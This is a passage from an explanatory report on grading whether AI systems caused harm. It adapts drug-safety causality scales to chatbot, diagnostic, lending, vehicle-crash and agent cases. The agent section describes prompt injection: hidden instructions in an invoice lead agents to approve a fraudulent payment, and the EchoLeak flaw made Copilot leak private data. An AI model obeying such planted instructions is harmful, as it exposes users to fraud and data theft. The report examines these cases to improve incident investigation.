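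For the third claim, Pierre and colleagues say only that the delusions arose largely without encouragement, and they quote none of GPT-5's replies. An assessor who relied on that remark would write "unlikely". If the patient's doctors can still obtain the log, they should write "pending".

A newspaper could quote "probable" from the middle row as though it described the whole illness, so the grade should never appear without the sentence it applies to. The middle row is also the least important of the three if her delusion would have been just as distressing with different content.

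### What each grade could justify

How certain someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do with the grade. Call the chance that the system contributed *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if it did contribute, and *C* the cost of acting if it did not. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If losing an important chat log is 99 times as bad as storing a useless one, a 1 per cent chance that the log is important is enough to justify keeping it. If blaming an innocent company is twice as bad as failing to blame a guilty one, blame requires a probability of guilt above about two-thirds. These weights are invented, and people will disagree about them, but hardly anyone would choose the same weights for both decisions.

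| Action | Lowest certainty that could be enough | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record | Any grade, including "unlikely" and "unassessable" | Protection for private conversations |
| Reporting the case | "Possible" or "unassessable" | Serious harm, and a clear label that the link is only suspected |
| Investigating | "Possible", or "pending" if better evidence is within reach | Someone with access to the logs and the version |
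| Changing the product | No fixed grade | Evidence that the output is dangerous and that the change would not cause worse problems |
| Assigning blame | "Probable" | A duty that someone failed to meet, and a fair hearing for both sides |

Keeping the record comes first because every other action depends on it. A case graded "unlikely" may look different after a hundred more cases arrive, but only if someone has kept the record.

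The threshold for reporting is harder to set. A marked-up draft on device incidents, available from the industry association Pharma Deutschland, contains two rival explanations of when a link is "reasonably possible". The first requires a causal link to be likely, while the second requires only that nobody can exclude the device as a contributory cause. Ms. A's first episode would clearly meet the second standard but might well fail the first.

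Investigators can also learn something from a group of weak cases. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety problem typically takes more than one report, and the centre judges a series of reports with criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. Suppose ten cases each have a 20 per cent chance that the chatbot contributed. If the cases are independent, the chance that it contributed to at least one is

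1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

That is ample reason to investigate, even though none of the ten would justify blame. But the cases may not be independent. If the main doubt in all ten is whether chatbots can cause this kind of harm at all, they could all be coincidences, and the true figure would be much closer to 20 per cent.

An engineer may have good reason to change a product without any graded case. For example, a replay may show that the product often gives dangerous advice, even though the one patient known to have received the advice ignored it. But a well-supported case may not justify a change that would deprive many other users of useful answers.

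Blame is different because it falls on someone for what happened to a particular person. A case is "possible" when another explanation is about as good or an important step is missing. If the system contributed to the harm in three out of ten such cases, a court that assigned blame in all ten would be wrong in seven. More reports of the same kind would not help the court identify the three real ones.

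Blame requires evidence that someone did something wrong, even when the grade is "strongly supported." *Assessing the unwanted*, a review of instruments for measuring the negative effects of psychotherapy, distinguishes malpractice from side effects, which even correctly performed therapy can cause. Similarly, an assessor could be almost certain that a chatbot's accurate explanation of a frightening diagnosis set off a panic attack and still find no fault in the explanation.

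## Whether different assessors reach the same grade

Two careful assessors using the Naranjo scale could give Ms. A's first episode scores of 1 and 6. A grade that depends so much on who assigns it is of little use to a court or a safety team. Researchers measure this dependence by having several people grade the same records independently and comparing the results.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two assessors give the same grade. It can be high even when the assessors barely distinguish between cases. In this invented example, two people grade 100 chatbot cases.

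| | Second assessor: "possible" | Second assessor: "probable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: "possible" | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First assessor: "probable" | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 84 cases. But each of them says "possible" 88 per cent of the time, so they would often match even if they handed out grades at random in those proportions. Chance alone would produce two "possibles" in 0.88 × 0.88, or 77.4 per cent of cases, and two "probables" in 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4 per cent. That makes about 78.9 per cent. Kappa (κ) measures how far the assessors get beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

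κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement, since the assessors agreed on only 4 of the 20 cases that at least one of them graded "probable".

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both assessors had split the cases evenly between the two grades and still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68. This makes it risky to compare kappas from different studies, so each study should publish its whole table.

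### The 1981 result and later ones

In the study by Naranjo and colleagues, pairs of assessors using only the conventional definitions agreed on 41 to 57 per cent of the 63 cases, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.37. Using the ten questions, they agreed on 83 to 92 per cent, with kappas from 0.69 to 0.86. They graded all the cases again about four months later, and each assessor repeated their own earlier grade in at least 80 per cent of cases.

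The conditions were favourable, though. The cases came from five leading medical journals, which tend to publish clear, well-documented reports. The six assessors were probably co-authors of the paper, because its author list consists of the three experts, two physicians and four pharmacists. Nobody graded the cases a second time without the form, so familiarity with the cases may explain a little of the improvement.

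Later studies tried other assessors, cases and methods. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, had a pharmacist and three final-year pharmacy students apply ten methods to reports from a Brazilian hospital. Arimone, Miremont-Salamé and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, had five senior experts judge cases without a set procedure. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* tested a flowchart meant to improve on the Naranjo scale. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, first measured agreement among their three experts because they needed reliable human grades to compare with a computer's.

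| Study | Assessors | Cases graded | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 | 63, from journals | Naranjo scale | 0.69 to 0.86 (pairs) |
| Arimone and colleagues | 5 | 31 | Unaided judgement, seven levels | 0.05 |
| *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability* | 7 | 37, from a journal | Liverpool flowchart | 0.43 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 4 | 44, from a hospital | Naranjo scale | 0.20 |
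| Varallo and colleagues | 4 | 44, from a hospital | WHO-UMC | 0.36 |
| Ha and colleagues | 3 | 337, from a US database | WHO-UMC, after training | 0.76 |

The drop in agreement after 1981 is probably due partly to the assessors, since those who design a form know what each question is supposed to mean, and a student with 12 hours of training has to guess more often. It is also due partly to the cases, because ordinary hospital reports leave more gaps to fill and vary less than a selection from the *Lancet*. Varallo and colleagues also blame the arbitrary weights that the methods give to each answer. They prefer the WHO-UMC system, but the two methods' margins of error (0.08 to 0.39 for Naranjo, 0.10 to 0.53 for WHO-UMC) overlap too much to show that it is better.

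Agreement also varies with the question. Arimone's experts agreed well (kappa 0.64) only on whether the reaction appeared where the drug was applied, came with a toxic blood level or showed up in a validated test. Chatbot cases almost never offer this kind of evidence. On every other criterion, the experts' kappa was 0.38 or lower. In the 1981 study, assessors disagreed most on question 5, about other causes, and pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer "I do not know". That answer scores differently from a "no", so an assessor's profession could change the grade.

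Ha's experts reached their high figure only after practice. They had set a target of 0.50 and missed it on their first practice set of 46 assessments. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.64 on a second set and then 0.76 in the study itself. Training clearly helps, but a group that has agreed through discussion on what "possible" means may still disagree with another group that has done the same.

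Some published figures compare two methods instead of two people. Mittal (2015), in *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo*, reports that the WHO system and the Naranjo scale gave the same grade to 88 per cent of 200 Indian reports, with a kappa of 0.70. The two assessors had settled their differences by discussion, so the figures do not show whether they would have agreed independently. In all 24 mismatches, the WHO system gave "possible" and Naranjo gave "probable". A reader who sees "probable" should therefore check which scale produced it.

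### Agreement is not correctness

Naranjo's team pointed out that assessors who agree "could also all be wrong". Checking for this would require cases in which researchers know for certain whether the drug was responsible, and ordinary case reports don't provide that certainty. Most researchers use the consensus of an expert panel instead.

Théophile, Arimone and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Three Methods (Consensual Expert Judgement, Algorithmic and Probabilistic Approaches)*, studied 50 cases from a drug safety centre in Bordeaux. Senior experts discussed each case until they agreed on a probability that the drug was the cause. Staff at the centre then assessed the same cases with the official French algorithm and with a newer method that calculates a probability.

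| Method | Sensitivity: share of cases the experts blamed on the drug that the method also blamed | Specificity: share of cases the experts did not blame on the drug that the method also cleared |
|---|---|---|
| French algorithm | 42% | 92% |
| Probability method | 96% | 42% |

The algorithm missed more than half of the reactions that the experts attributed to a drug. The probability method found nearly all of them, but it also implicated the drug in most of the cases where the experts didn't. The probability method would suit a team looking for cases to investigate, and the algorithm would suit someone assigning blame.

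These percentages measure how closely a method agreed with the expert panel, which was itself unsure in ten of the 50 cases, where it settled on a probability of exactly 50 per cent. If the experts shared a mistaken belief about a drug, a method that repeated the mistake would score well. This risk is greater for chatbots, because no expert has seen many cases and most have read the same few reports.

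### What "possible" tells a reader

Assessors use the middle grades far more than the others. All 200 of Mittal's cases came out as "possible" or "probable", and the lymphoma study described earlier rated every drug "possible" on two scales. The grade attracts cases because it accepts both a rival explanation and missing information, and most reports have at least one of these. (The French algorithm has a different default. It rated 74 per cent of the Bordeaux cases "doubtful".)

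A later French study tested the Naranjo scale on 59 reports. An expert panel blamed the drug in 50 of them, or 85 per cent. On the scale, 36 cases scored "possible", and the published error rates imply that the panel blamed the drug in 29 of those, or 81 per cent. Learning that a case had scored "possible" would therefore barely have changed the probability that the panel blamed the drug.

The scale's apparent accuracy in that test depended almost entirely on whether "possible" counted as blaming the drug, so a company and a family could each quote the reading that suited them. Counting it gave a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 11 per cent, while not counting it gave 42 and 89 per cent.

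A chatbot case graded "possible" needs its reasons printed beside the grade. The grade may mean that sleep loss explains the episode equally well, which a reader can check, or that nobody has obtained the chat log, which somebody may be able to fix.

### Language models as assessors

The FDA received more than two million reports about drugs in 2025, far more than experts can grade by hand, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can grade them. The following studies tested the same skill that assessors need to judge harm from an AI system, though none of them involved such harm.

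The early results were poor. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 150 reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, using WHO's procedure for vaccines. Across the procedure's questions, median agreement with a human expert was 71 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53 per cent for Gemini, compared with 94 per cent between two humans. Gemini often answered the questions sensibly but drew the wrong conclusion from its answers.

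Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested small models trained on medical texts. The best model matched the experts' final grade in about 63 per cent of 150 reports. When a report lacked information, the experts often answered "unknown", while the models tended to give a confident answer anyway. The two human experts reportedly agreed on every question in every report. This agreement is so much higher than in the results above that the experts may have followed unusually firm rules or not worked entirely independently.

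A larger and newer model did not necessarily do better. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, GPT-5.2 graded 723 reports on the Naranjo scale and matched the experts' final grade in 45 per cent. Its total scores barely correlated with theirs (0.08). Much of the disagreement came from question 2, on timing. The reports rarely gave treatment dates, so the experts scored 0 in 99 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.2 often inferred that the timing was right and gave 2 points.

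Agreement rose to 72 per cent on 100 of the reports when the researchers adjusted how randomly the model chose its words, case by case, to bring its answers closer to the experts'. But no single setting worked better across all cases, and an assessor with a new case has no expert answer to use in choosing a setting. The 45 per cent agreement is therefore the better guide to how this model would perform in practice.

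Ha and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 337 assessments their experts had graded with the WHO-UMC categories. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.64. When it graded the same cases five times, its grades agreed with one another at 0.92. This was more consistent than the experts were with each other, but the model still often disagreed with them. It did worst on the assessments the experts had graded "possible", grading 28 per cent of them "possible", 41 per cent "unlikely" and 32 per cent "probable".

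The most elaborate attempt, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (October 2026), divides the work among four AI agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one decides whether the event is something a doctor can observe, and one weighs the clinical evidence. The final grades matched the experts' for 79.4 per cent of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement was 88 per cent on cases the experts called "doubtful" and 69 per cent on those they called "possible".

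That is better than the earlier attempts with the Naranjo scale, but no better than the best result that Ha and colleagues got with the WHO-UMC categories. Several details also make the result less impressive. The agents wrote explanations, which a human junior assessor turned into scores. A junior assessor had also drafted the expert grades used for comparison, and if this was the same person, part of the agreement is between two sets of judgments by one person. A single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. On five of the ten questions, agreement was perfect because every answer on both sides was 0. On question 5, where Naranjo's assessors had disagreed, kappa was only 0.27.

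Two design choices would matter a great deal for chatbot cases. MARCA's rules class every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, so a psychosis would earn no point for objective evidence even if several psychiatrists observed it. The software cut each case description to 1,400 characters, but a heavy user's transcripts can exceed a million words.

Models do better when they only have to pick a suspect. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, asked models which drug on a patient's list was the most likely cause. The models picked one of the experts' suspects in 87 to 92 per cent of the cases that could be judged, about the same as pharmacy students (87 per cent) and better than the original reports (78 per cent). But the experts often named two or more suspects, and any of them counted as correct.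 An assessor in a chatbot case also has no complete list of suspects to choose from.

All of these models had stronger successors by December 2026, which may well do better. Language models are suited to searching a very long log for the first mention of an idea. An assessor could use one to find the relevant passages, then check them without accepting the model's grade.

### When a model grades its own maker's product

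Suppose a company uses its current model to grade harm attributed to an earlier one. The two may have been trained on similar data and similar human ratings. If that training rewarded flattery as if it were kindness, the newer model may not mark the older one's flattery as a fault. Some experiments have also found that language models rate their own writing more highly than people do. The company also chooses the grader's instructions, and could change them until the results looked better.

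A competitor's model avoids some of this, but its maker has an interest in the opposite result, and the model may have been trained on much the same text. It is more useful to test the grader for bias directly. Investigators can give it the same log twice, once with the true product name and once with a rival's, and see whether the grade changes. They can also have another model reword the chatbot's replies without altering their meaning, in case the grader recognises the style. If either alteration changes the grade, nobody should rely on that grader for the company's cases.

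### Who should do the grading

Human assessors have interests too. The provider of a chatbot holds the logs, the old versions and the engineers who understand them, and it may lose money or its reputation if the grade is high. The family holds the medical history, the messages and the memories. They may be seeking compensation or need an explanation that doesn't involve anything they did. Their lawyers are paid to find the strongest case. Each side can also influence the grade without lying, by being slow to hand over what it has.

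Drug safety has never fully solved the problem of conflicts of interest, since companies assess many of the reports about their own products. In a small example from the study of medical models by Heckmann and colleagues, one of the two people who set the reference grades was a doctor at Novo Nordisk. The sample included semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk makes, and tirzepatide, a competing drug from Eli Lilly. Nothing suggests that this affected the grades, but readers can't check that from the totals.

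The provider could give the whole log, and the family the whole history, to an assessor whom neither side chose or pays directly. Both sides could correct factual errors before the grading but not comment on a draft grade. If no neutral assessor is available, each side could grade the case separately and publish its answers to every question. Readers could then see whether the two sides disagree about a fact, such as when the sleeplessness began, or about what the fact means.

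Assessors who are independent of both sides may still be biased. A psychiatrist who has written a book about the dangers of chatbots may lean one way, as may an engineer who hopes to work for the company. Assessors should declare such interests, and the test described next would show whether they matter.

### How to test an AI version

The illustrative scale proposed earlier has never been tested. To test it, researchers could recruit perhaps a dozen assessors from psychiatry, drug safety and AI engineering, and have each grade the same cases alone. The assessors would not know who had supplied a case, whether anyone had sued, or how others had graded it. The researchers would remove the names of companies and products, although some assessors would still recognise a chatbot from its style.

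They would also need a comparison with the Naranjo scale or unaided judgement, because the psychotherapy checklist changed its users' conclusions so little. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) used a randomised design so that four assessors could apply two methods to 48 cases without a waiting period between methods. With the same design, each assessor could use the new scale on some cases and the comparison method on others.

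The researchers would include some cases where the AI system almost certainly contributed to the harm and some where it almost certainly did not, to test whether assessors are correct as well as whether they agree. The deciding fact should appear deep in a long record, as it might in real life.

| Planted case | Result from a scale that works |
|---|---|
| A man who had taken his tablets correctly for years copies a bizarre schedule that the chatbot invented, and blood tests confirm the overdose | "Strongly supported" |
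| Hospital notes show that the injury was complete before the person's first conversation | "Unlikely" |
| Two records are identical, except that the chatbot brings up the delusion first in one and the user does in the other | A higher grade for the first record |

The third row tests whether the transcript affects the grade at all, which it hardly does on the Naranjo scale.

The researchers would want around 60 planted cases in which the chatbot contributed to the harm and 60 in which it did not, because smaller numbers leave too much uncertainty about an assessor's error rate. If an assessor correctly finds that the chatbot did not contribute in 15 out of 15 cases, their true error rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. With 60 out of 60, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. The researchers would have to write many of the cases from scratch,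 since so few real cases have a certain answer, and keep them unpublished so that no language model could learn them in training.

Researchers would use real cases to test how grades change when new records arrive. Assessors would first see an incomplete file and give a grade and a percentage. Later they would receive the missing document, such as the full log or the clinic's notes, and grade again. If their judgements are sound, the percentages should rise in some cases and fall in others, and the changes should roughly cancel out. If the average falls from 40 to 20 per cent whenever medical notes arrive, the assessors were giving too much weight to the chat log when they had little else. The researchers must choose which document to hold back without reading it, or they might pick the most surprising one and cause the shift themselves.

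People also tend to stick to their first answer, so another group of assessors should see the complete file from the start. If the groups give different grades for the same evidence, the order of the documents is affecting the result. The researchers could also check the scale's completeness label, because grades based on a "thin" record should change more than those based on a "partial" one.

Before starting, the researchers should publish the results that would count as failure. For example, they might decide to abandon the scale if kappa is no higher than with unaided judgement, or if assessors blame the chatbot in more than 5 per cent of the planted cases where it played no part in the harm. Language models could grade the same files under the same rules, which would test them more fairly than comparing them with one panel's opinion.

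## Harms that do not fit the method

The scales and tests discussed so far suit cases in which someone talks to a chatbot and then comes to harm. But AI systems also read scans, refuse loans, steer cars and carry out tasks online. Some of these uses leave much better evidence than a conversation does, while with others nobody can tell which people the system harmed, or when.

### Missed diagnoses

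An AI system marks a mammogram as normal and the radiologist agrees. A year later the patient has cancer, and other doctors can see the tumour on the old image. The system's error is easy to prove, because the hospital still has the image and can run the same version on it again. The questions about stopping and restarting are useless, since the radiologist read the image only once. Competing causes still matter, and the main one is that the radiologist might have missed the tumour without any help from the system. (Under the European Commission's draft, the radiologist's agreement doesn't clear the system.)

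Experiments show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

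| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion | Share of mistakes after wrong suggestions that correct ones would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | At least 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | At least 75% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | At least 68% |

The last column gives the lower limit on the probability of causation, assuming that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. An assessor shouldn't apply these percentages directly to a patient, because the product was simulated, its suggestions were wrong unusually often, and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings.

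The study also compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, has the same limitation. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The trial had no third group working without AI, which it would have needed to compare AI advice with none.

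For a single patient, an assessor can show the original image to other radiologists, some with the system's suggestion and some without. The image should be one of many, so that nobody knows it matters. Say that 14 of 20 radiologists miss the tumour with the suggestion and 5 of 20 miss it without. The chance that the suggestion made the difference is then at least

(0.70 − 0.25) / 0.70 ≈ 64%

With so few radiologists, the 95 per cent interval for this figure runs from about 20 to 84 per cent. The best evidence would be the radiologist's first impression, recorded before the system displayed its answer. If the radiologist had written "suspicious" and then changed it to "normal" after seeing that answer, there would be little doubt that the system had contributed.

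### Refused loans and job applications

When a lender's program refuses an application, an investigator can often rerun the application with one detail changed, such as the applicant's sex. If the program always gives the same answer to the same application, and the change turns the refusal into an approval, that detail decided the outcome. Drug safety assessors never get such a direct answer about what would have happened otherwise, and an investigator who has one learns nothing more from the Naranjo questions.

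An unchanged refusal is weaker evidence, because a program can pick up the same information from other parts of the application. In 2018, Reuters reported that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon had marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. Changing the box for the applicant's sex would not have helped someone whose CV contained that word.

The test is also less decisive when the process is partly random, as when a language model sorts CVs. If the model rejects a woman's CV in 48 per cent of runs and the same CV with a man's name in 40 per cent, an investigator would need about 600 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the investigator could conclude only that there was at least a 17 per cent chance (8/48) that her name caused the rejection.

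A group can be harmed even when no individual victim can be identified. In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men, all equally creditworthy, apply to a lender that has money for 120 loans.

1. The program puts the women in a random order, and does the same for the men.
2. It approves the first 50 women and the first 70 men.
3. A fair program using the same two lists would have approved the first 60 of each.

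The women in places 51 to 60 therefore lost their loans because of the unequal rule. If the lender kept the lists, anyone can name these women. If the program discarded them, we know that exactly ten women lost loans because of discrimination, but each of the 50 women the program refused has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the ten.

If all 50 sued separately, and each had to prove that she would probably have got a loan under the fair rule, they would all lose. Rating the refusals one at a time has the same effect, since none would be graded "probable".

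Approval rates across all the applicants are much better evidence here. Real applicants differ in income and debts, so the investigator has to compare similar people and again deal with confounders. But once the comparison is sound, the lender can remedy the harm without identifying the ten. It could reconsider all 50 applications or divide the value of ten loans among the 50 women. American courts have sometimes divided the value of lost promotions among the candidates when nobody could tell which of them would have been promoted.

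One open problem that Sidhu and colleagues list is how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread across many people. In the loan example, recording one incident with ten unidentified victims would be more accurate than recording 50 doubtful incidents.

### Vehicle crashes

Crash investigators rarely need a scale to work out the order of events, because modern cars record much of what happened. They can also reconstruct the collision physically or simulate it with a different driver. The hardest question is usually what the actual driver would have done in a different car.

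On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was severely injured.

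The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the pretrial evidence. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it did not warn him about them or brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, for no recorded reason. The car had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned it. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot on.

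Hardly any of this would affect a Naranjo score. The crash would score about 3 points, which counts as "possible". It would get 1 point for earlier reports of similar crashes, 2 for timing and 1 for objective confirmation, and lose 1 because a distracted driver could have caused the crash alone. The total would be the same if the car had sounded an alarm for the last ten seconds.

To go further, an assessor has to say what the car should have done differently. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features the plaintiffs said were missing, and each implies a different comparison.

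| Missing feature | How it might have prevented the crash | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on where drivers can use Autopilot | McGee would have had to steer, so he might have left the phone on the floor | Drivers without Autopilot also use phones and run that stop sign |
| A camera that monitors the driver | The car could have warned him when he looked down | He had carried on after many earlier warnings |
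| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car could have slowed down without him | The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the brakes |

The Chamber argues that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for dangers that aren't there. If the Chamber is right about cars made in 2019, the third comparison may be with a car that Tesla could not feasibly have built.

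The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, accepted that it would be "speculative" to say McGee would not have been using his phone if he had been driving without Autopilot. She also thought that changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. This second opinion depends on the question she had called speculative, because he would then have been driving without Autopilot. People are plausibly less likely to reach for a phone when they have to steer, but the two sides disputed this.

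A physical reconstruction of a crash, like a replay of a conversation, is only as good as its match with the original conditions. Tesla's expert ran crash tests in three phases, and the plaintiffs objected that the conditions were not similar enough to the real crash. Tesla replied that only the third phase was meant to recreate it.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The 33 per cent is Tesla's share of the responsibility, not the probability that Autopilot contributed. A jury has to find that a product probably contributed before it can divide the responsibility, so if the jurors had been only 33 per cent sure of that, Tesla should have won.

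The percentages divide responsibility, which depends partly on how badly each side behaved, so the figure does not mean that a better car would have prevented a third of the harm. McGee could have avoided the crash by watching the road, and if the plaintiffs were right, a better-designed car would have avoided it too. Both causes could therefore be "decisive" on the illustrative scale.

The same split can also have different legal results depending on who was injured. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67 per cent responsible would recover nothing for his own injuries. The people McGee's car hit were bystanders, so Tesla had to pay its share of their compensation, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

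The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

Precise records help only if investigators can get them. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A single measurement, such as how far the driver pressed the accelerator, can change a case. In a Texas crash described in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.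 McGee had pressed his no more than 20 per cent of the way, and his car kept steering.

### AI agents

When an AI agent causes a loss, the chain of events may involve several models, tools and people. In a hypothetical case, a small firm uses one agent to read its email and another to pay its bills. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions for any AI system reading it to mark the bill as approved. The first agent passes the invoice on as approved, the second prepares the payment, and a tired bookkeeper confirms it, so the firm loses £20,000.

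Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for finding the causes of such incidents. They borrow from aviation and other industries, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an operator's mistake back to the organisation's decisions. They sort the possible causes of agent incidents into three types.

| Type of factor | What it covers | In the invoice case | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
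| System | How developers trained and built the agent | Nothing filtered out hidden instructions | Change logs, the surrounding software and its logs, access to the same version |
| Contextual | The task, tools and information in this particular use | The fraudulent invoice, and the second agent's access to the bank account | The firm's instructions, the original email, each tool's permissions and state |
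| Cognitive | Errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts | The first agent treated text in an invoice as an instruction from the firm | All inputs and outputs, and any reasoning the agent wrote down |

System and contextual factors make cognitive errors possible, and those errors come just before the harm. Ezell and colleagues stress that they use "cognitive" to describe flaws in what an agent visibly does, without assuming that it thinks as a person does. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its output.

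EchoLeak, a 2025 security flaw, shows why the records matter. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could suggest factors of all three types from public information. But they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or had distinguished the two and followed the hidden text anyway. These errors may need different fixes.

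The framework produces hypotheses about causes, whereas causality assessment estimates how likely one of them is to have made a difference. A factor can be present, and worth fixing, without having changed the outcome. If the firm's second agent paid every bill under £25,000 whether or not anyone had approved it, the hidden text had no effect on this payment. An engineer should still add the filter, because the next invoice may be larger. But someone deciding who should bear this loss would not treat the hidden text as a cause of it.

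Grading can be easier for agents than for chatbots. In the invoice case, the first agent's output goes to other software rather than a person, so an investigator can use a test bank account to replay the whole chain up to the bookkeeper. Deliberate rechallenge is also harmless here. But the investigator has to restore every tool to its earlier state, and an outside website may have changed since.

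Such tests can also show why causes don't divide neatly into shares. Suppose the false payment reaches the bookkeeper in 60 of 100 runs with the original set-up, in 3 of 100 when the investigator adds a filter for hidden text, and in 20 of 100 when the investigator instead tells the second agent to check new bank details. The filter prevents 95 per cent of the false payments and the instruction 67 per cent. The total exceeds 100 per cent because either change would have stopped many of the same payments. The runs can't show whether the bookkeeper would have noticed a warning.

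### Slow harms

All these cases include an event with a date, even if nobody can name the victims, but some harms have no such event. A man who has let an AI system write his letters for three years may find that he can no longer write a good one himself. A woman's opinion of a neighbouring country may harden over hundreds of conversations with an AI system about the news. Neither could say what day the harm began, so the timing questions have no answer. Seeing whether the harm fades after the person stops using the system is also a poor test, because a lost skill may return only with practice.

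It may be unclear whether a harm has occurred. Many people became worse at mental arithmetic after they bought calculators, and few of them regret it. An assessor would have to decide in advance how much loss of skill, or what kind of change in belief, counts as harm.

Such cases are also unlikely to reach an assessor. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, so they have to rely on reports from the people affected. But someone whose beliefs have changed gradually may think they have learned something and see no reason to report it.

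Researchers can detect a small change across many people that would be invisible in any one of them. Suppose that a chatbot moves each user's opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that people's answers typically drift by about 10 points over a year anyway. No assessor could pick out the chatbot's effect in one person's answers. If researchers randomly gave 10,000 people access and compared them with 10,000 people without it, the standard error of the difference would be

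√(10² / 10,000 + 10² / 10,000) ≈ 0.14 points

so an effect of 2 points would be unmistakable. The measurements have to start before people use the system, because nobody can later reconstruct what they used to believe. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants, had a suitable design for this kind of question, but two weeks is very short for a harm that may take years.

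Sometimes a slow harm leads to a sudden one that an assessor can grade. A nurse who has relied for two years on an AI system to calculate doses might make a serious mistake on a day when the system is out of service. The mistake has a date, and comparing her current skill with tests from before she used the system could show whether her skill had declined. The exposure would be the two years of use, and the outage would be part of how the harm happened. An assessor who looked only for outputs from the day of the mistake would miss the exposure, because the system produced none that day.

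### Harms that an AI system prevented

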